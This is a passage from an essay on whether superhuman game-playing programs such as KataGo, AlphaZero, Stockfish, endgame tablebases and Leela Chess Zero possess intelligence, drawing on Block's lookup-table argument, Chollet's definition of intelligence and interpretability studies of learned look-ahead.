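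A player can be far better than everyone else on average and still lose occasionally. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023) partly supports this defence of KataGo, since the positions where it fails rarely occur when humans play each other. But an opponent who knows the method can produce them reliably, so the failures are rare only as long as few opponents know it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that KataGo wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 10% against people who know the ring method. If a fraction *p* of its opponents know the method, it wins 0.99 − 0.89*p* of its games overall, so it loses more often than it wins once *p* passes about 0.55. We therefore can't judge how good KataGo is from its average win rate without knowing whom it plays.

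Judging players by their worst results wouldn't be fair to KataGo either. Every human has a terrible worst case too, since even Shin expects to lose an ordinary game against KataGo. KataGo is odd because it loses to players who are *bad at Go*. Tseng and colleagues account for this by calling a program "human robust" if nobody can make it commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't commit. None of the programs they defended met this standard.

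Jebari and Lundborg can still say that AlphaZero is better than any human at chess, if they mean that it gets better results against the opponents it is likely to meet. This is a reasonable meaning of "better", but it is a claim about a record, and the critic would rather call AlphaZero superhuman or highly capable at chess. KataGo shows that even "superhuman" may need a qualification. "Typically superhuman at Go" is easy to understand, but "typically superintelligent at Go" is much stranger, perhaps because we expect an intelligent player to see through a simple trick after falling for it a few times.

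Jebari and Lundborg might call this expectation one of the misleading connotations of "intelligence". It has some basis, though, because people who can win at Go usually understand the game in a way that also works in unfamiliar positions. KataGo's strong play doesn't guarantee such an understanding, even of the rules. In an attack that doesn't use rings, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it would need to capture one back, but the rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position. KataGo trained under this rule, and its network even receives an input marking the moves that the rule makes illegal.

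The ring attack shows a similar gap. A novice can easily be taught to defend against it, and can then handle rings of different sizes and with different stones inside them with about equal ease. KataGo learned to deal with the rings in its training games but kept losing to slightly different ones.

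## What faculties superhuman performance at one task requires

A chess program can play some positions perfectly without planning, learning or judging anything. An *endgame tablebase* is a database of every position that can arise with a small number of pieces on the board. For each position, it records the result of perfect play by both sides and a measure of how far off any win is. To choose a move, the program looks up the positions it could move to and picks the one with the best result.

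The program that builds a tablebase works backwards from checkmate. It lists every legal arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks those where Black is in checkmate. Then it marks the positions from which White can reach a marked position in a single move, and those where every move Black has leads to a marked position. It repeats these two steps until it can mark no more. It does the same for Black's wins, and the remaining positions are draws.

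A chess tablebase for king and queen against king lists fewer than 40,000 positions. Each extra piece multiplies the number by about sixty. The seven-piece tablebase, completed in 2018, covers about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ positions and takes up 18.4 terabytes.

Chess tablebases contain forced wins that take more than 500 moves, far beyond what any person could work out. By Jebari and Lundborg's test, then, a tablebase is superintelligent at winning endgames. It is a real counterpart to the device that stores the factors of a large number, since a computer worked out the moves when it filled the table and they only have to be looked up during a game.

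### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary table of this kind to argue that intelligent behaviour doesn't require intelligence. He considers the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways. If programmers wrote down every one in which the partner's replies are sensible, a machine could find a stored conversation that matches what the judge has typed so far and print the next line.

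The machine would converse as well as a person for the whole hour, but Block thinks it would be no more intelligent than a toaster. He attributes the intelligence it shows to its programmers, and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the agent produces it.

The usual objection is that nobody could build the table. If the judge can make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of twenty turns, the table needs 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Block accepts that the machine is impractical, but his claim is about what the word "intelligent" means, so the machine only has to be possible in principle.

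Both sides can be right, because Block's machine is a counterexample to defining intelligence by behaviour, but behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence when the task is too large to store. Seven-piece chess endgames are small enough to store, so perfect play in them is very weak evidence of intelligence. The whole game is too large. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, puts the number of chess positions at 10⁴⁷, about 2 × 10³² times the number in the seven-piece tablebase. A program that plays well from the first move must therefore be doing something other than looking up answers.

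### Search

Deep Blue played chess by searching ahead. Programs of its type search through their own possible moves, the opponent's replies, their answers to those, and so on to some depth. They score the position at the end of each line and then work back, on the assumption that each side will choose its best move. In Deep Blue's time, programmers and strong players chose the features of a position that determined its score and weighted them by hand.

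A method called *alpha-beta search* saves much of this work. Suppose a program has found that a bishop move keeps the game level. It then considers a knight move and finds that the first reply it checks wins the program's queen for nothing. It can reject the knight move without checking the other replies, because they can't make that move any better.

According to Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second in its 1997 match against Kasparov, who examined roughly two. If those figures are close to right, Kasparov was far better than the machine at choosing which positions to consider. The two played at a similar standard using very different methods, so it is risky to infer an agent's faculties from its results.

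The open-source chess program Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but neural networks now score the positions. Its developers removed the last handcrafted scoring rules in version 16.1.

### How AlphaZero learns and plays

AlphaZero starts with the rules of the game and a neural network with random weights, so the network's outputs are useless at first. The network takes in a position and returns a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* between −1 and 1 that predicts the result.

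Before each move, AlphaZero runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which simulates many continuations from the current position. The simulations favour moves to which the network assigns a high probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a position that isn't yet in the tree, the network evaluates it. After the simulations, the search converts the number of times it tried each move into a probability *q* for that move.

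Silver, Hubert and colleagues describe the training in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). It is a loop:

1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself, with a search before every move.
2. The rules give the result *z*, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
3. Training adjusts the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *q* log *p*, plus a small penalty for large parameters.
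4. The adjusted network guides the searches in the next games.

The first part of the formula pulls the network's prediction towards the actual result, and the second pulls its move probabilities towards those of the search. If the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search gives it 60% after following up the consequences, training will raise the network's probability. The network gradually learns to rate moves as the search would have, without searching, and this improves the next search too.

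AlphaZero trained on chess for about nine hours, with 5,000 specialised processors generating the games. It overtook the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours. In a 1,000-game match against that version, the fully trained program won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It examined about 60,000 positions a second against Stockfish's 60 million, and still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Silver and colleagues suggest that the network lets AlphaZero concentrate on the most promising lines, which they call arguably a more humanlike way to search.

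AlphaZero played only other programs in these matches. We infer that it can beat any human at chess because it beat Stockfish, which can. The KataGo defeats show how such an inference can fail.

The name "AlphaZero" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to a training method or to one of the players the method produces. *Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that it is possible to be general *and* strong. The method is general across board games, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy for each game, so each player specializes in one. Jebari and Lundborg are describing one of these players when they write about AlphaZero's desire to arrange chess pieces.

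### Strong chess without explicit search

Strong chess play may not require search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) collected 10 million games that people had played online and used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained neural networks to predict these estimates, of which there were about 15 billion. To play, the program uses a network to score each legal move once and picks the move with the highest score, without searching through the moves that could follow.

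The largest network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. Memorization can't explain this, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before. The network also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, only 1.33% of which started from a position in the training data.

Ruoss and colleagues compared it with other programs in a tournament. The ratings below use the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead should score about 76%.

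| Program | Searches during play? | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Ruoss and colleagues' largest network | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela Chess Zero, move probabilities only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero, 400 simulations per move | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
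| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per move | Yes | 2935 | 100% |

Search clearly helps. AlphaZero with search should score about 98% against a version of itself that uses only the move probabilities. The searchless network also had a much lower online rating against other programs (2299) than against people. Ruoss and colleagues offer several explanations, including that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable and that programs are better at exploiting the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

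The network needed some help from search even against people. It has no memory of its earlier moves, and its training data scored every forced win at 100%, whether checkmate was three moves away or ten. In a winning position it could therefore switch between plans without finishing the game, so Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them looked winning. Stockfish had also done the equivalent of 8,864 days of searching to produce the training data. The experiment therefore moves most of the search from the game to the training, much as a tablebase does, but unlike a tablebase, the network has to generalise to new positions.

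### Looking ahead inside a network

A network that doesn't search explicitly might still do something similar internally. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off its external search and examined the network alone. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't, since simple rules of thumb are less likely to solve these.

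Leela's network keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues took a chess puzzle, changed the board slightly so that the solution no longer worked, and ran the network on both versions. Then they copied the numbers for one square from the changed version into the original run to see whether the network's choice of move changed, which would show that the choice depended on those numbers.

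Changing the numbers in one of the middle layers for the square the player will move to after the opponent's reply typically lowers the probability of the correct first move, by the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 13%. This happens even though nothing in the input marks that square as special. On a logarithmic scale, the effect is less than a third as large for the most important unrelated square.

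They also trained a simple decoder to read the player's next move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same decoder trained on a network with random parameters, so the decoder can't have been solving the puzzles itself.

These puzzles favour look-ahead, and Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela uses it in every position. They also tested only one line of play per puzzle, whereas a search compares several. To address this, Cruz (2025) tested puzzles with two good lines in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Interfering with the squares that matter to one line often made the network choose the other. Cruz also found traces of the player's moves up to the seventh move, counting both sides' moves, though the seventh was hard to decode and seems to be near the limit.

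A chess network can find a solution internally and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that Leela's network would choose at each layer and found 8,648 puzzles where a middle layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Nearly half of these puzzles end in checkmate. The look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the last layers replaced the solution with a quieter move. In 87% of the puzzles, the solution involves sacrificing a piece. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the network's bias toward safe play, it solved 71.7% of them.

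Leela's network therefore seems to contain both a limited form of planning and a set of habits that sometimes override it. Human players also make this sort of mistake, but few strong players would see a checkmate in two and play something else because it felt safer.

### Planning on a board and planning in general

This evidence suggests that the superhuman chess systems built so far use something that deserves to be called planning. But it isn't obvious that this planning can serve many different goals, as a cognitive faculty should.

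Suppose someone wants a program to get a knight to a corner of the board as fast as possible, regardless of who wins. A tablebase is useless for this because it stores only results and distances to a win. Deep Blue's search would work with a new way of scoring positions, and AlphaZero's tree search would work with a retrained network. Both programs contain the rules for how the pieces move, and those rules can be used for any goal about the board.

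Neither program could plan a train journey. AlphaZero's tree search, which Silver and colleagues call "general-purpose", could in principle compare routes as easily as chess moves, but it needs a model that gives the result of each action. The rules of chess provide a complete and exact one. Nobody can give an agent equally exact rules for missed connections or the behaviour of ticket inspectors, so an agent that plans in the real world has to learn a model of it and act sensibly when the model is wrong.

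Leela's internal planning is even harder to reuse, because it relies on components with no obvious use outside chess. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that follow the moves of a knight, 27 for the bishop and 29 for the rook. When they stopped the relevant ones from tracing the effects of the player's next move, the network became much less likely to solve chess puzzles.

So the critic should accept that AlphaZero differs from the do-nothing agent in having faculties and using them to achieve its goal. But these may not be the faculties people have in mind when they call someone intelligent, because a person who is good at planning can usually plan more than one thing.

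### Skill and the efficiency of learning it

The AI researcher François Chollet would locate AlphaZero's intelligence, if it has any, in its training. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which he defines as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. His measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much experience it had, and how far the task required it to go beyond that experience. His reason is that designers can give a system almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough built-in knowledge or training data, so skill alone is little evidence of a system's intelligence.

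The three agents come out very differently:

- *The do-nothing agent* has perfect skill, but there was never anything to learn.
- *The tablebase* has perfect skill too. All of it was there from the start, and no position requires it to go beyond what it stores.
- *AlphaZero* learned its skill from little more than the rules, and it copes with positions it has never met. But it needed a lot of experience. Ruoss and colleagues put its training at 44 million games, and someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

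Kosoy's measure gave the device with the stored factors credit for work that somebody else had done. Chollet's definition fixes this by crediting whatever did the learning. But the agent Jebari and Lundborg describe is the finished chess player, which no longer learns. The training method does the learning, and it has no desire to arrange chess pieces.

Chollet's definition seems too strict as a complete account of intelligence. A grandmaster who lost the ability to form lasting memories could still work out a brilliant reply to a move she had never seen, and it would be odd to deny that this took intelligence. The same could be said of AlphaZero's play in a new position. Perhaps working out an answer and learning how to work out answers are both signs of intelligence, and a tablebase does neither.

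### Narrow tasks that need wide knowledge

Board games are unusual because everything that matters to the goal is on the board. Jebari and Lundborg's *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* describes an imaginary Iron Ore AI whose goal takes five or six words to state, but which soon needs to know far more than metallurgy. It has to understand that people would resent being moved off the land above the ore, and prepare for their resistance.

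A task can also require wide knowledge without giving an agent many ways to act. A translation program only turns one text into another. But the text might be a contract, a recipe or a joke about a politician, and to translate the joke well, the program must somehow take account of who the politician is. In chess, no fact about the outside world makes a move better or worse, except perhaps a fact about the opponent.

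It is therefore plausible that a narrow agent could be superhuman at some tasks, but doubtful for others. A translation program, for example, might need such broad knowledge that it would be specialised only in what it does with that knowledge.

### Specialised and general-purpose systems

The strongest chess programs are still specialised ones. Stockfish, which only plays chess, consistently takes first place in engine championships, according to its developers. In their tests, Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, gains up to 44 Elo points over the previous version. Chess-specific design also helps neural networks. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the networks in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela team, play better than their own at a similar size and need less computing because they are adapted for chess.

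For comparison, Ruoss and colleagues included GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a language model that learned mainly by predicting text, and it solved 66.5% of the puzzles. Without search, AlphaZero solved 56.1% using only its move probabilities and 82% using only its predictions of the result. Against other programs online, the language model was rated 1755, compared with 2940 for Stockfish 16 with 1.5 seconds a move. With that rating gap, the language model should score about one point in every 900 games against Stockfish. The model dates from 2023, so these figures are a poor guide to how well current general-purpose models play.

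In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that two specialised mathematics systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Their 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal. AlphaProof learned with AlphaZero's method, treating a proof rather like a game. It wrote its proofs in a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People had to translate the problems into that language first, and some solutions took up to three days.

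A year later, Google DeepMind reported that a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest. It read the problems in ordinary language, worked within the contestants' time limit, and scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal.

The comparison is imperfect because the two contests set different problems and AI can improve a lot in a year. The Gemini model had extra training in mathematical reasoning and access to a collection of good solutions, while AlphaProof began from a language model that had already learned from a wide range of text. Neither system was purely general or purely specialised, and both have since had successors.

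Breadth would plausibly help more in mathematics than in chess. AlphaZero can generate all the chess experience it needs by playing against itself. Mathematicians have spent centuries developing concepts and tricks that aren't obvious from the axioms, and a system that has read about them doesn't have to rediscover them. It also has to understand the question it is given.

None of this could establish that generality is *necessary* for superhuman mathematics. Gemini's better result means only that it outperformed the specialised systems of the time, and a later one might overtake it. Showing that generality is unnecessary for a task is much easier, because one specialised program that beats every human is enough, and chess has had such programs for decades.

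General-purpose systems may eventually match specialist ones. A system that can write and run software could download Stockfish and copy its moves. It would win because it was general enough to find the right tool, but Stockfish, a specialist, would still be choosing the moves.
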